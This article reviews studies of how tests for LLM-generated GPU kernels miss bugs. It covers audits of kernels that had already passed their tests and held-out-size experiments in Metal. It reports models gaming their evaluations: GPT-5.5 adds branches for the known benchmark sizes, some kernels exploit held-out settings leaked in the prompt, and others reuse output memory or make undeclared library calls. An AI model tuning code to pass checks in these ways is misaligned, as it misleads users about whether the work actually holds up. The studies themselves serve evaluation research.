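Four of the eleven strategies rejected some of the 16 correct kernels. The worst two, a set of extreme input values and Li and colleagues' full suite, each rejected seven. The full suite's rejections came from 14 failures on fp32 values near the top of the format's range. Six were mismatched NaN patterns and eight were errors above the tolerance. The saved records don't include the outputs, so it isn't clear whether the kernels or the tolerances were at fault.

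### From ten planted bugs to thousands

Sarkar chose and planted the bugs, and says the results don't measure any real model's error rate. The percentages also depend on the mix of bugs. A set with eight softmax-style bugs and two missing factors would have made regular sizes look much worse at exposing bugs.

Du and colleagues argue that checking a test against about ten hand-planted bugs measures little. They wrote rules that each make one small change to a program, such as deleting a bounds check or rounding the number of tiles down. They applied the rules to CUDA kernels that correctly solve 188 KernelBench tasks, which produced 10,303 altered kernels. They kept 7,384 for scoring, each of which fails on at least one input that the original kernel passes.

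KernelBench's five random inputs at the stated size missed 16.9% of these planted bugs. They missed 8.7% of arithmetic changes, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and 22.9% of changes to boundary handling. Du and colleagues attribute the higher rate to aligned sizes, where the code for leftover elements never runs.

Alignment probably explains only some of the roughly 400 boundary faults that KernelBench missed. About 200 of them come from three boundary rules that skip the first or last step of a loop, and such a fault takes effect at every size. It can pass because one missing term in a long sum falls within the tolerance, as with the eight lost products at K = 4,104. A stricter tolerance or a large value in the last position would expose it, but an awkward size might not.

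These faults are also artificial, and Shi warns that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Some real bugs combine the same causes, though. Shi describes one in vLLM, a library for running language models, where a wrong memory offset corrupted the output when a sequence began inside a chunk longer than one tile. The library's test missed the bug because it used tolerances of 0.5 at most chunk sizes and compared only part of the output. Finding out how common such bugs are in generated code requires audits of real kernels. One such audit, *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026), found 600 buggy kernels among 6,988 that had passed their tests.

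## Audits of generated kernels that had already passed

Three audits in 2026 retested generated kernels that had already passed some test. Their headline failure rates range from about 25% to 67%, but the audits count very different things as failures, including lost NaNs, missing fp16 support and calls to NVIDIA's libraries. Only one audit deliberately changed the input shapes.

### How Shah and Shrestha chose 2,638 kernels

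Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha published the earliest of the three audits, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, in August. Their kernels came from a dataset that Liu, Xu and colleagues built for training a smaller model in *Dr. Kernel* (2026). To build it, Liu and Xu's team asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton replacements for PyTorch programs, with five turns for each program. After each turn, their test program, KernelGYM, ran the kernel and returned either an error report or timings and a profile.

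The dataset has 8,920 records, each ending in one kernel. Shah and Shrestha narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They kept 3,134 kernels from seven classes of operation: matrix products, attention, softmax, scans (such as running totals), normalisations, convolutions and reductions.
2. Of these, 2,970 had a recorded speedup above zero.
3. Of those, 2,919 took at least one floating-point array as input, which the checks need.
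4. They removed 281 that hit compiler or test-environment errors, which left 2,638.

The dataset has no column for correctness, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as a sign that the kernel had passed, which is reasonable because KernelGYM times only kernels that its correctness test accepts. But when they ran a copy of KernelBench's original test on the 2,638 kernels, 166 (6.3%) failed. Some may have passed earlier with other random inputs or other software, and some may never have been correct.

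### Twelve checks

The reference for each kernel was the PyTorch module it replaces, run in fp32. If the module couldn't run on an input, that input didn't count against the kernel. Each percentage below is out of the kernels to which that check applied, and one kernel can fail several checks.

| What the kernel must do | Kernels that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Return NaN and infinity wherever the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
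| Give correct values on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep an fp32 running total when the inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| Keep the rounding error of a sum within a bound that grows as √N | 351 | 13.7% |
| Work in fp16 and bf16 as well as fp32 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat subnormals (the very smallest numbers a format can hold) as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
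| Sum correctly on inputs that punish a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Return identical bytes in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Compute correct gradients | Not applicable | – |
| Fit the hardware's limits once compiled | Not applicable | – |

In all, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one check or did not run. Several of the checks depend on a tolerance, which a critic could call too strict. Shah and Shrestha therefore made a separate count of failures that no tolerance could excuse:

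- 868 kernels failed the check for NaN and infinity.
- 126 gave different outputs when run again on the same input.
- 62 did not run.
- 25 returned memory that a later call would reuse.
- 16 caused a GPU error during the checks.

Some kernels appear in more than one group, and the total is 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%.

One matrix-multiplication kernel returns the same block of memory on every call, so a second call overwrites the first result. An ordinary test misses this because it compares each output immediately, before the next call. Shah and Shrestha attribute the kernel's recorded speedup of 4.04 to this memory reuse.

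Varying outputs are less clearly a defect, because they can come from ordinary rounding when thread blocks finish in a different order.

Most of the 39.5% comes from the check for NaN and infinity. Without it, the figure falls to 229 kernels, or 8.7%. A kernel can lose a NaN even when its code has no obvious mistake. For example, Triton's maximum function by default ignores a NaN and returns the other number, so a ReLU written as max(x, 0) turns NaN into 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

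Shah and Shrestha admit that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. They count the failures because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, and the module passes the NaN on. Their practical reason is that, while writing their own kernels, they noticed two bugs because the resulting NaNs spread to the output. A kernel that replaced the NaNs with ordinary numbers would have hidden both bugs. This is a good reason to prefer kernels that preserve NaN, but a kernel that fails the check can still be correct on every ordinary input.

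The 62.1% is less sensitive to this choice and would be 42.9% without the NaN and infinity check. It is also not mostly due to tolerance. KernelBench's original test accepted 1,487 kernels that failed the new checks and rejected only 14 that passed them. With KernelBench's stricter fp32 tolerance, 1,263 kernels still passed its test and failed the new checks.

Shah and Shrestha also traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 broken outright and 8 dependent on the tolerance, and ruled the other 7 out of scope. Because they chose the 31 to cover every kind of failure, these proportions don't apply to the whole collection. Still, some of the disputed kernels have no clear defect.

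### Kernels that failed at a new shape

The shape check reran each kernel with other batch sizes, sequence lengths and widths. It applied to roughly 2,320 kernels, and 420 of them failed. Many modules restrict which dimensions can change. For instance, a linear layer with weights for 512 inputs accepts any number of rows but not a row of 513 numbers, so a test can vary only the batch size.

The 420 include kernels that gave wrong values at the new shape and kernels that refused to run. A refusal does much less harm, because the program stops instead of continuing with bad data. It is also the right behaviour for a kernel declared for only one shape. Shah and Shrestha don't separate the two in their tables, but they report that adding outright refusals would add 40 kernels and raise the 39.5% to 41.1%.

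Of the 420 kernels that failed the shape check, at most 131 failed only that check, because leaving it out would lower the 62.1% failure rate by at most five percentage points. The remaining 289 or more also failed another check. Some of them may be wrong at every size, and others may have a second failure unrelated to size, such as a lost NaN. The totals therefore don't show how many kernels are right at their original shape but wrong at another.

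Shah and Shrestha ran the checks on seven kernels of their own to see whether the checks reject good kernels. All seven passed every check that applied, but the shape check applied to only one, so this is weak evidence that it doesn't reject good kernels. A calibration test on an operation known to be correct gives stronger evidence. The operation's rounding error was 147 times smaller than the shape check's tolerance, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain many of the 420 failures.

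The shape check had also exposed a real fault in one of the seven kernels. The kernel took the number of channels from its input without checking that it matched the number in its weights. Shah and Shrestha added the missing check to both the kernel and its reference.

They then tested kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer archive, which Sakana had called verified. They took the first 214 suitable Level 1 kernels that the archive marks as correct, and one timed out. The other 213 all failed at least one check, mostly because they support only fp32. Excluding the precision checks, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed. Of these, 37 failed on shape, 9 on subnormals, 4 on repeatability and 1 on values, with some overlap.

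The 37 shape failures are 17.4% of the sample, close to the 18.1% for the Triton kernels. They are easier to interpret here because only one kernel gave wrong values on varied inputs at its own shape. At least 31 of the 37 passed every other check, except possibly precision. These kernels generally work at the size they were tested on and fail at another.

Even so, a kernel written for its task's one size can fail here without violating its specification. The first 214 kernels are also not a random sample, and the archive contains many kernels for the same task.

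### KernelMutate: 548 kernels that passed five draws

KernelMutate, the November study that also reran Sarkar's planted bugs, mainly examined 838 real CUDA kernels. Li and colleagues took 526 from samples published with KernelBench, 227 from the AI CUDA Engineer archive and 85 from CUDA-L1, a reinforcement-learning system. The source collections had accepted all of them.

The study began with an ordinary retest that used five random draws at the recorded shape and an fp32 tolerance of 0.0001. The retest accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and reached no verdict on 113. Increasing the number of draws from five to 32 raised the rejections only to 179, so further draws from the same distribution would have found few additional failures.

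Li and colleagues then varied the values. Their fullest suite used 21 kinds of input, including very large numbers, all-negative arrays and arrays with most elements set to zero, along with fp16, bf16 and a different memory layout. Together with several smaller sets of tests, it gave these results for the 548 accepted kernels:

| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in fp32 | 136 | 24.8% |
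| Failed only in fp16 or bf16 | 362 | 66.1% |
| Failed only under tools with their own rules | 12 | 2.2% |
| No failure found | 38 | 6.9% |

Of the 362 kernels in the second row, 359 don't run on 16-bit inputs. One is a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, which matched the reference on all 48 fp32 inputs in a follow-up test. Given fp16 inputs, it stops at a data-type check before the custom kernel starts. The published evaluation setting for the KernelBench samples is fp32, and Li and colleagues found no established promise of 16-bit support in the other two collections. Adding the 136 and the 362 gives 90.9%, but most of that figure reflects missing 16-bit support.

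The 136 fp32 failures also vary in seriousness. Three examples come from CUDA-L1:

- **A ReLU that overwrites its input.** It replaces negative numbers with zero in the original array, so any later code that needs the old values gets the wrong ones. On non-negative test data nothing changes. On an array with both signs, the test found differences in half of the 1.6 billion input elements.
- **A normalisation with a small constant added.** The constant, 10⁻¹², prevents division by zero, but the reference doesn't have it. With extremely small inputs, the two produce infinities in different places.
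- **A nearly correct result.** Of 277 million outputs, 403 exceeded the tolerance, by which point the largest error was about 0.0002.

The ReLU kernel could corrupt a larger program. The normalisation kernel uses a different numerical convention, and the third kernel might pass with a slightly looser tolerance.

The normalisation also shows how testing at a fixed size can leave a kernel untested. Its wrapper uses the custom CUDA code only for arrays of up to 1,048,576 elements and calls PyTorch for anything larger. The recorded input has 1.88 billion elements, so every test at that size runs PyTorch, and the custom code would first run when a program used it on small enough arrays.

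In another case, the custom code does not run at any size. One KernelBench sample, a version of the image network MobileNetV1, defines its own convolution but uses only PyTorch layers in its main function. It passed all 24 tests that counted. When Li and colleagues connected the custom convolution, it returned a 32 × 224 × 224 array instead of a 10 × 32 × 112 × 112 one, because it left out the batch dimension and didn't halve the height and width. The next layer then stopped with an error.

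KernelMutate's contracts, which define the valid inputs for each kernel, keep the recorded shapes. Li and colleagues scheduled some runs with batch sizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64, but only as diagnostics, so failures in those runs could not add to the totals. The 24.8% therefore measures what five random draws miss at one shape, and there could be further failures at other shapes that it does not include.

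Broader testing also takes longer. By the study's accounting, the five-draw test took about 1.5 minutes of GPU-machine time per kernel and the full suite 4.7 minutes. A version that chose tests partly by looking for risky patterns in the code took about 3.5 minutes and found failures in the same kernels as the full suite. But for 16 of the accepted kernels, it found only a 16-bit failure where the full suite found an fp32 one.

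### KernelAudit: three separate judgements

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, gave 716 records to six programs that test generated kernels and compared their verdicts with its own. The programs came from KernelBench, robust-kbench, Liu and colleagues' KernelGYM, CUDA-Agent, DeepReinforce and MusaCoder. The DeepReinforce and MusaCoder tests were reconstructed from published descriptions.

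Most of the records came from CUDA-L1 (241) and the AI CUDA Engineer archive (229). The rest included Triton kernels from two other benchmarks, eight handwritten kernels and 60 controls that deliberately hand their work to NVIDIA's libraries. The audit judged each record in three ways:

- **Output.** Does the kernel match the reference? The tolerance depends on how far the reference's own fp32 output differs from its fp64 output.
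- **Implementation.** Does the kernel do the main computation itself, or does it call a library that the task forbids?
- **Measurement.** Does the reported time cover all the work needed to produce the output?

A kernel fails the audit if it fails any of the three checks. It passes only if it passes all three and the task meets some further conditions. Otherwise, the audit gives no verdict.

The audit program judges a kernel's implementation mainly by experiment. It records which PyTorch library operations the kernel calls and selects those that do a large part of the main computation. It then reruns the kernel on the same inputs with the results of those operations replaced by random noise. If the final output changes noticeably, the kernel depends on that library work. A separate method, which can detect library calls that bypass PyTorch, compares the names of the GPU kernels that run with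 a list of 23,666 names from cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks.

The audit passed 172 records, failed 397 and abstained on 147. Of the failed records, 118 failed output checks and 313 failed implementation checks, and some failed both. No record failed on measurement, but this is weak evidence that the measurements were sound, because the audit missed a control that hid work on a separate GPU stream.

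Li and colleagues found that, depending on the test program, 51.7% to 66.9% of the kernels it accepted failed the audit. These rates exclude kernels on which the audit reached no verdict. They cover all seven collections, including the controls, which raise the rate for programs that don't check for library calls. On CUDA-L1 and the archive alone, the range is 56.1% to 70.8%.

Forbidden library use accounts for most of these false accepts. On the same two collections, 4.0% to 10.1% of the accepted and decided kernels failed the output check, while 51.9% to 67.5% failed the implementation check. KernelBench lets a model replace part of a PyTorch program and keep the rest, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original prompts contain no general ban on library calls. Banning them is reasonable when measuring whether a model can write a matrix multiplication. But a user who only needs the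 right answer may not care whether a kernel calls cuBLAS, and one that does may even be safer at unusual sizes.

A handwritten Llama layer in robust-kbench passed all 16 output tests, although NVIDIA's library kernels took 99.6% of its GPU time. The audit failed it, but two human reviewers called it clean because its author had openly described the matrix products as "unchanged GEMMs" (general matrix multiplications).

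These reviewers judged a sample of 120 records without seeing the audit's verdicts, under a rule that allowed declared library use. By their standard, an estimated 44.2% to 51.6% of the accepted and decided kernels in the two main collections were defective. The audit failed about 96% of the kernels they considered defective. It also failed about 37% of those they considered clean, at least partly because it had a different rule on libraries.

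KernelAudit also provides little evidence about shape. Its general plan allows for other shapes, but when a task doesn't support them, the program runs more random draws at the usual shape instead. One of its controls, a kernel deliberately specialised to a single shape, passed the output check on one ordinary input, 14 further random draws and a set of repeated calls. Li and colleagues couldn't establish why it passed, but none of those tests was designed to change the shape. The control failed the audit only on implementation.

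Repeated calls exposed a fault in a kernel that computes exponentials and square roots. Its first answer was correct, but three-quarters of the elements were wrong on the second and third calls. A test that creates a new copy of the program for every input could miss this at any size.

### False rejects and abstentions

Each of the six programs also rejected 9 to 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, a false-reject rate of 5.2% to 12.2%. The table covers all seven collections. The false-accept rate for each program can be calculated from the counts in *KernelAudit*.

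| Test program | fp32 tolerance | Accepted and decided kernels that failed the audit | Passing kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 330 of 493 (66.9%) | 9 of 172 (5.2%) |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 298 of 453 (65.8%) | 17 of 172 (9.9%) |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 265 of 416 (63.7%) | 21 of 172 (12.2%) |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 269 of 430 (62.6%) | 11 of 172 (6.4%) |
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 203 of 360 (56.4%) | 15 of 172 (8.7%) |
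| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 169 of 327 (51.7%) | 14 of 172 (8.1%) |

The top three programs, as tested here, only compare outputs. The tolerance in robust-kbench is a thousand times stricter than in KernelGYM, but its false-accept rate is only about three percentage points lower, and it has more than twice as many false rejects. A stricter tolerance can't detect forbidden library use, because the library's output is correct. CUDA-Agent and MusaCoder check for library calls and have the lowest false-accept rates.

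Tolerance may not explain every false reject, because the counts include kernels that a program couldn't evaluate. Results also depend on whether a program measures relative or absolute error. One kernel for tanh, a common activation function, had a relative error of 34% on at least one element because the correct value was very close to zero, but its largest absolute error was 0.0000002. Of the 172 passing kernels, 69 had a relative error above 0.00001 somewhere, so a test with that relative tolerance and no absolute tolerance would have rejected at least 40% of them.

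*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes the same kind of mistake in its own test program. The program divided each error by the reference value but let the divisor fall as low as 10⁻¹², which made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. The project found ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, four of them by running a handwritten kernel known to be correct through the whole process.

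An auditor can avoid some false verdicts by abstaining, as KernelAudit did for 20.5% of its records overall and 38% of those from CUDA-L1. The most common recorded reason was that the reference's own fp32 and fp64 outputs differed too much to allow a useful tolerance. Other reasons included timeouts, missing code and uncertainty about whether the kernel and reference had the same weights.

Human reviewers found defects in 8 of the 19 abstentions in their sample, so an abstention doesn't mean that a kernel is probably fine. For CUDA-L1 and the archive, the false-accept range would fall to 49.2–60.3% if every accepted but undecided kernel were counted as good, and rise to 61.5–75.3% if they were all counted as bad.

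Li and colleagues also tried using the audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, with five candidates per task. When they chose the first candidate that passed an ordinary test program, they got a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the program. Human reviewers considered 15% to 41% of those kernels unsafe, again counting undeclared library use as unsafe. With the audit, they got a kernel for only 62 tasks (27%), and one or two of those kernels were unsafe. For the other 170 tasks, a user would have to keep the original code or find more evidence.

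### Why the percentages can't be combined

The table lists the archive sample separately because Shah and Shrestha scored it differently.

| Audit | Sample | Did the shape vary? | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha, Triton | 2,638 GPT-5 kernels with a recorded speedup | Yes, where the PyTorch module allowed it | Failing any of ten checks, or not running |
| Shah and Shrestha, archive | 213 Level 1 CUDA kernels marked correct | Yes, where the PyTorch module allowed it | Failing any check except those on precision |
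| *KernelMutate* | 838 CUDA kernels marked correct, of which 548 passed a retest | No, not in tests that counted | A mismatch or error in fp32, with 16-bit failures counted separately |
| *KernelAudit* | 716 records, including 60 controls and 8 handwritten kernels | Little or no evidence that it did | Wrong output, forbidden library use or misleading timing |

Averaging the three audits' results would mix these definitions and could count the same kernel more than once, because all three drew on the AI CUDA Engineer archive and two also drew on CUDA-L1.

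Results differ widely even on the archive alone. Shah and Shrestha found wrong values in 1 of 213 kernels. KernelMutate's five-draw retest rejected 95 of 227, and 35 of 229 failed KernelAudit's output check. The audits selected different kernels and used different tolerances and software, and KernelMutate also counts kernels that fail to load. These choices can affect the result more than the quality of the generated code does.

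The share of wrong kernels among those that pass a test also depends on how many wrong ones the model writes. Suppose a test accepts every correct kernel and one in ten wrong ones. If a model writes 50 correct kernels and 50 wrong ones, 55 pass, and 5 of those 55 (9%) are wrong. If a better model writes 90 correct kernels and 10 wrong ones, 91 pass the same test, and 1 of those 91 (1%) is wrong.

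Many of the kernels are also old. The KernelBench samples make up 63% of KernelMutate's collection, and their dataset was last updated in February 2025, according to Scaling Intelligence's Hugging Face page. The AI CUDA Engineer archive dates from the same month. Shah and Shrestha's main sample is newer but comes from one model, GPT-5, and one set of prompts. Later models may make fewer mistakes, or different ones. Measuring their error rate would require new kernels from those models and a statement of which inputs each kernel is meant to support, so that an auditor could tell a bug from an unsupported input.

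## Kernels tuned on some sizes and measured on an unseen one

An auditor looking at a finished kernel often can't tell which sizes its author meant it to support. Someone running the search can settle this in advance by asking for a kernel that works at any size. They can then tune it on a few sizes and measure it once, at the end, on a size not used for tuning.

In two 2026 papers, Víctor Gallego tested kernels on a size not used in tuning. The kernels were written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, May 2026) set ten tasks from scientific computing, such as fluid simulation and Fourier transforms. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) added Metal-ZK, a set of twelve cryptography tasks, and analysed the two sets together.

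### The search loop

Each task has three known configurations and one held-out configuration. A configuration is a size plus any other settings the task has, such as a prime modulus. Each run starts from a simple, correct kernel and repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the task description, the best kernel so far, its own last attempt and their results, then writes a new kernel.
2. A program compiles the new kernel, checks its output and times it at the three known configurations.
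3. If the new kernel scores higher than the best so far, it takes its place. Otherwise the old one stays.
4. The program returns the error messages, or the speed at each known configuration, to the model.

Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds, and one task had 25. After the last round, the program measured the starting and final kernels at the held-out configuration and never gave the model those results.

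For each known configuration, the program divides the kernel's speed by the hardware's estimated maximum speed. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output is wrong. Fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 0.2, the cube root of their product. Doubling the speed at one of the three sizes raises the score by 26%.

Gallego ran Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 once on each task, using an Apple M1 Pro. All 30 Metal-Sci runs finished, as did 35 of the 36 in Metal-ZK. A run counts as a win if the final kernel scores at least 1.05 times as high as the starting kernel. The win carries over if the final kernel is also correct at the held-out configuration and at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel there.

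### Sixteen wins that did not carry over

Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) did not carry over to the unseen size. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 20% to 43%, even if we treat the runs as independent.

Every held-out configuration in Metal-Sci is a new size. In Metal-ZK, one task changes only the size. The others change something else, such as the modulus, the hash function or the distribution of the input data, and often the size as well.

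| What changed | Wins | Did not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Other settings or data | 31 | 8 (26%) |

The clearest failure at a new size is GPT-5.5's kernel for the 3D Fourier transform. A Fourier transform turns a list of N numbers into N frequencies. Computing each output directly takes N multiplications, while a fast Fourier transform shares work among the outputs and needs only log₂N stages. The task transforms a cube of N × N × N numbers, one line at a time, in each of the three directions. The known values of N are 32, 64 and 128, and the held-out value is 256. The final kernel chooses its method like this:

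```
if N = 32:         fast transform written for 32
else if N = 64:    fast transform written for 64
else if N = 128:   fast transform written for 128
otherwise:         direct sum, N multiplications per output
```

The kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel at the known sizes, the best result of the three models. At size 256, it runs the last line, which does 256 multiplications per output. The starting kernel has 8 stages, so this is about 32 times the arithmetic. The output was correct, but each transform took more than four times as long (0.23 times the starting kernel's speed). The slowdown is less than 32-fold, probably because the starting kernel spends much of its time moving data.

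No known size reaches the last line, so improving it would not have raised the score. If that line had called the starting kernel's code, the kernel would have kept its gains at the three known sizes and lost almost nothing at 256.

GPT-5.5 also wrote special code paths for measured sizes in two lattice simulations. The fluid simulation has one for grids 256 wide. It was 1.33 times as fast as the starting kernel at the known sizes (64, 128 and 256) but only 1.01 times as fast at 192. The simulation of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, has special paths for widths of 256, 1,024 and 2,048. It was 1.09 times as fast as the starting kernel at the known sizes but only 0.88 times as fast at 1,536. When explaining this approach, GPT-5.5 wrote that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

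Opus's kernels for the same two simulations have no such branches, but their speedups also fell, from 1.46 to 0.97 and from 1.13 to 0.94. The Ising kernel already ran at 0.96 times the starting kernel's speed on both of the larger known grids, so it must have run about 1.6 times as fast on the smallest to average 1.13. The loop kept it because the gain on the smallest grid outweighed the two losses in the geometric mean.

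Timing noise could explain some of these lattice results. In another Metal-Sci task, a heat simulation, Opus and GPT-5.5 found nothing better than the starting kernel, so the program compared that kernel with itself. The held-out ratios should have been 1 but were 0.86 and 0.82. An error that large could have pushed any of the four lattice kernels below 1.05. The heat simulation depends heavily on memory speed and may be noisier than the Ising model, but only repeated timings would show which of the four slowdowns are real. The Fourier kernel's ratio of 0.23 is far below the ratios this noise produced.

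### Wrong answers and a slowdown without a branch

Two kernels gave wrong results at the held-out configuration. One, by Opus, draws random samples from a probability distribution over d variables. The known values of d are 8, 16 and 32. Opus wrote a version for each, with d fixed in the code so that the compiler could unroll every loop. At d = 8, this raised the speed from 121 to 970 billion operations per second. The kernel uses the matching version when d is 8 or 16, and the version for 32 in every other case.

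At the held-out d = 24, the kernel therefore treats lists of 24 numbers as if they had 32. It runs without an error, but the covariance of its samples is about ten standard deviations from the correct value. At the known sizes it was 10.6 times as fast as the starting kernel and passed every check.

The other wrong kernel, by Gemini, was 36.5 times as fast as its starting point on a task that does arithmetic modulo a prime. The held-out configuration uses a different prime. Gemini had written code for that prime that replaces a slow division with multiplication by a precomputed constant, but the constant, about nine billion, was off by 5. None of the known configurations uses that code, so the error did not show up until the final test.

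Opus sped up a routine for multiplying binary polynomials by giving each thread a table of 16 entries. In the known setting, each thread uses the routine three times, and the kernel was 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel. In the held-out setting, each thread uses it 15 times, so the compiler runs out of registers and moves data to slower memory. The kernel then ran at 0.34 times the starting kernel's speed, one of the worst slowdowns, though it involved no new branch. A change of size can have the same effect as this change of setting. In the sampling task, for example, the storage each thread needs grows with d.

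### Types of failure

Gallego sorts the cases into four types, plus a benign group. The table separates changes of size from other changes.

| Type | Size only | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| A: tuned for the tested configuration, correct but slow elsewhere | 3 | 6 |
| B: wrong on a path that no known configuration runs | 1 | 1 |
| C: written for a held-out setting that the prompt disclosed | None | 4, which all passed |
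| D: a method that suits the tested sizes or data | 2 | 1 |
| Benign: no room for improvement at the held-out size | 2 | None |

Type A includes GPT-5.5's three kernels with size branches and the polynomial routine. Opus's two lattice kernels are type D because they don't check for particular sizes.

The third type D kernel, by Gemini, adds points on an elliptic curve into numbered buckets and assigns one thread to each bucket. The known data spreads the points evenly across the buckets, but the held-out data sends about 38% of them to one bucket, so one thread does much of the work while others wait. The speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02, although the number of points was one of the known sizes.

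In the two benign cases, memory bandwidth left almost no room for a speedup at the larger sizes. Opus's wave simulation got its speedup of 1.26 from the smallest grid, 64 × 64 × 64. At 128 × 128 × 128, both the starting kernel and the new one reach 97% of the estimated limit, so the speedup is 1.00. The speedup of Gemini's kernel for an integer version of the Fourier transform fell from 1.40 to 1.01 at about a million elements for the same reason. Nothing is wrong with either kernel, but someone who works only at those larger sizes would gain almost nothing from using them.

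A language model assigned the types by reading the code, the results and the models' explanations, and Gallego reviewed the assignments. A second language model, without seeing the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Most of the disagreements were close calls, such as whether a kernel without a new branch belongs in type A or D, so the counts in the table are approximate.

### When the prompt names the held-out setting

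Three Metal-ZK task descriptions named the held-out setting by mistake. One mentioned the hash function SHAKE128, and Gemini's kernel had a special branch for exactly that function's parameters. Four kernels of this kind passed the held-out test, running 4 to 16 times faster. Gallego counts them as wins that carried over, which gives the headline failure rate of 30%. Counting them as failures would raise it to 38%.

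To test the effect of disclosing the held-out setting, Gallego reran the three tasks twice with each model, once with the original description and once with that setting removed, for 18 new runs. With disclosure, four of the nine final kernels had a branch for the held-out setting, but none of those four model-and-task pairs produced one when the description omitted it.

GPT-5.5 did write one such branch without disclosure. It was for 32-byte hashes, the held-out width in one task, probably because 32 bytes is a standard width. GPT-5.5 also tuned the code for other widths, and the kernel was 20.8 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out test. Its run with disclosure had produced no such branch.

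Disclosure did not raise the overall pass rate, which was seven of nine with it and eight of nine without. The only task where results changed between pass and fail was Kyber, an encryption scheme, where the held-out setting was a different modulus:

| Model | Held-out speedup, setting disclosed | Held-out speedup, setting removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
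| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Gallego emphasises the last row, where disclosure seems to have hidden a slow general path. But the other two models did better without the disclosure, and with only one run per cell, all three changes could be due to chance. The branches are stronger evidence that the models used the disclosed settings, because they contain the exact numbers from the prompt.

### The 37 wins that carried over

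The other 37 wins (70%) carried over to the held-out configuration, 33 of them without a branch for a disclosed configuration. In 15 of those 33, the speedup was at least as large at the held-out configuration as at the disclosed ones.

All three models succeeded on a task from plasma physics, which repeatedly finds the largest value in a grid and then updates every point. The known grids are 65, 257 and 513 wide, and the held-out one is 129. Opus had a speedup of 1.89 on the known grids and 2.05 on the held-out one, compared with 2.89 and 2.91 for Gemini and 1.93 and 1.86 for GPT-5.5. The Opus and Gemini kernels find the largest value by comparing numbers in pairs, then comparing the larger ones in pairs, until one is left. Gemini's kernel also reads four numbers at a time. These methods can work at many grid sizes.

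Several successes came on the same tasks as the failures above. The table shows what the successful kernels did differently.

| Task and model | Known | Held-out | Why the gain survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform, Gemini | 1.19 | 1.20 | One fast method for every tested N |
| Random sampling, Gemini | 10.7 | 17.6 | A general path for other values of d |
| Random sampling, GPT-5.5 | 7.19 | 18.6 | A version for d = 24, and a general path |
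| Arithmetic with a new prime, GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 27.2 | The correct constant for the other prime |
| Binary polynomials, Gemini | 3.44 | 4.13 | A method that needs fewer registers |

Gemini's Fourier kernel works in groups of 32 threads that can exchange numbers directly. It uses these exchanges for the first five stages, then shared memory for however many remain. At the known sizes it gained much less than GPT-5.5's kernel, but at 256 it was about five times as fast as that kernel.

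The sampling kernels show that a kernel can include code for particular sizes and still have sound general code. GPT-5.5 wrote separate versions for d = 8, 16, 24 and 32, and general code for everything else. Its kernel gave up some speed at the known sizes, where Opus's and Gemini's both gained more than tenfold, but it was the fastest of the three at the unseen size, d = 24.

Some kernels needed no special cases. Opus's kernel for elliptic-curve arithmetic reads the modulus at run time and passes it to every operation. Its speedup was 2.70x on the known curve and 2.71x on a different one.

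Other speedups persisted at the held-out size but were smaller. All three models sped up a simulation of gravity between bodies by factors of 2.00 to 2.83 at the known sizes, but only 1.24 to 1.50 at the held-out one. The speedup from Opus's kernel for the bucket task fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counts as a success because it is above the threshold.

A larger test at NVIDIA also found that most gains held on settings not used for tuning. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, had an AI agent tune an attention kernel for seven days on eight combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking. They then timed it on 80 combinations, 72 of them new. The kernel beat NVIDIA's cuDNN library on 68 of the 80, by 10% on average, and beat the expert-written FlashAttention-4 kernel on 74, by 3% on average.

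The average gain over cuDNN was larger than on the original eight combinations, where it was at most 3.5%. Much of the increase came from very long sequences in batches of four or more, where the new kernel beat cuDNN by 21% to 24% but FlashAttention-4 by only 1% to 3%. This suggests cuDNN is unusually slow at those shapes. All the sequence lengths were powers of two, so the check didn't cover lengths that leave a tile partly filled.

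### Repeating the search

To see how much depended on chance, Gallego reran three of Opus's Metal-ZK searches:

- **A chain of hashes.** The first run had carried over fully, with speedups of 17.3 and 17.5. The second gave 17.6 at both the known and held-out configurations.
- **The sumcheck task, a step in some cryptographic proofs.** The held-out speedup was 0.89 both times, but for different reasons. The first kernel had a fast path for one setting of the problem, while the second had faster arithmetic for only one of two primes.
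- **Binary polynomials.** The second search found nothing faster than the starting kernel, so there was no win to carry over.

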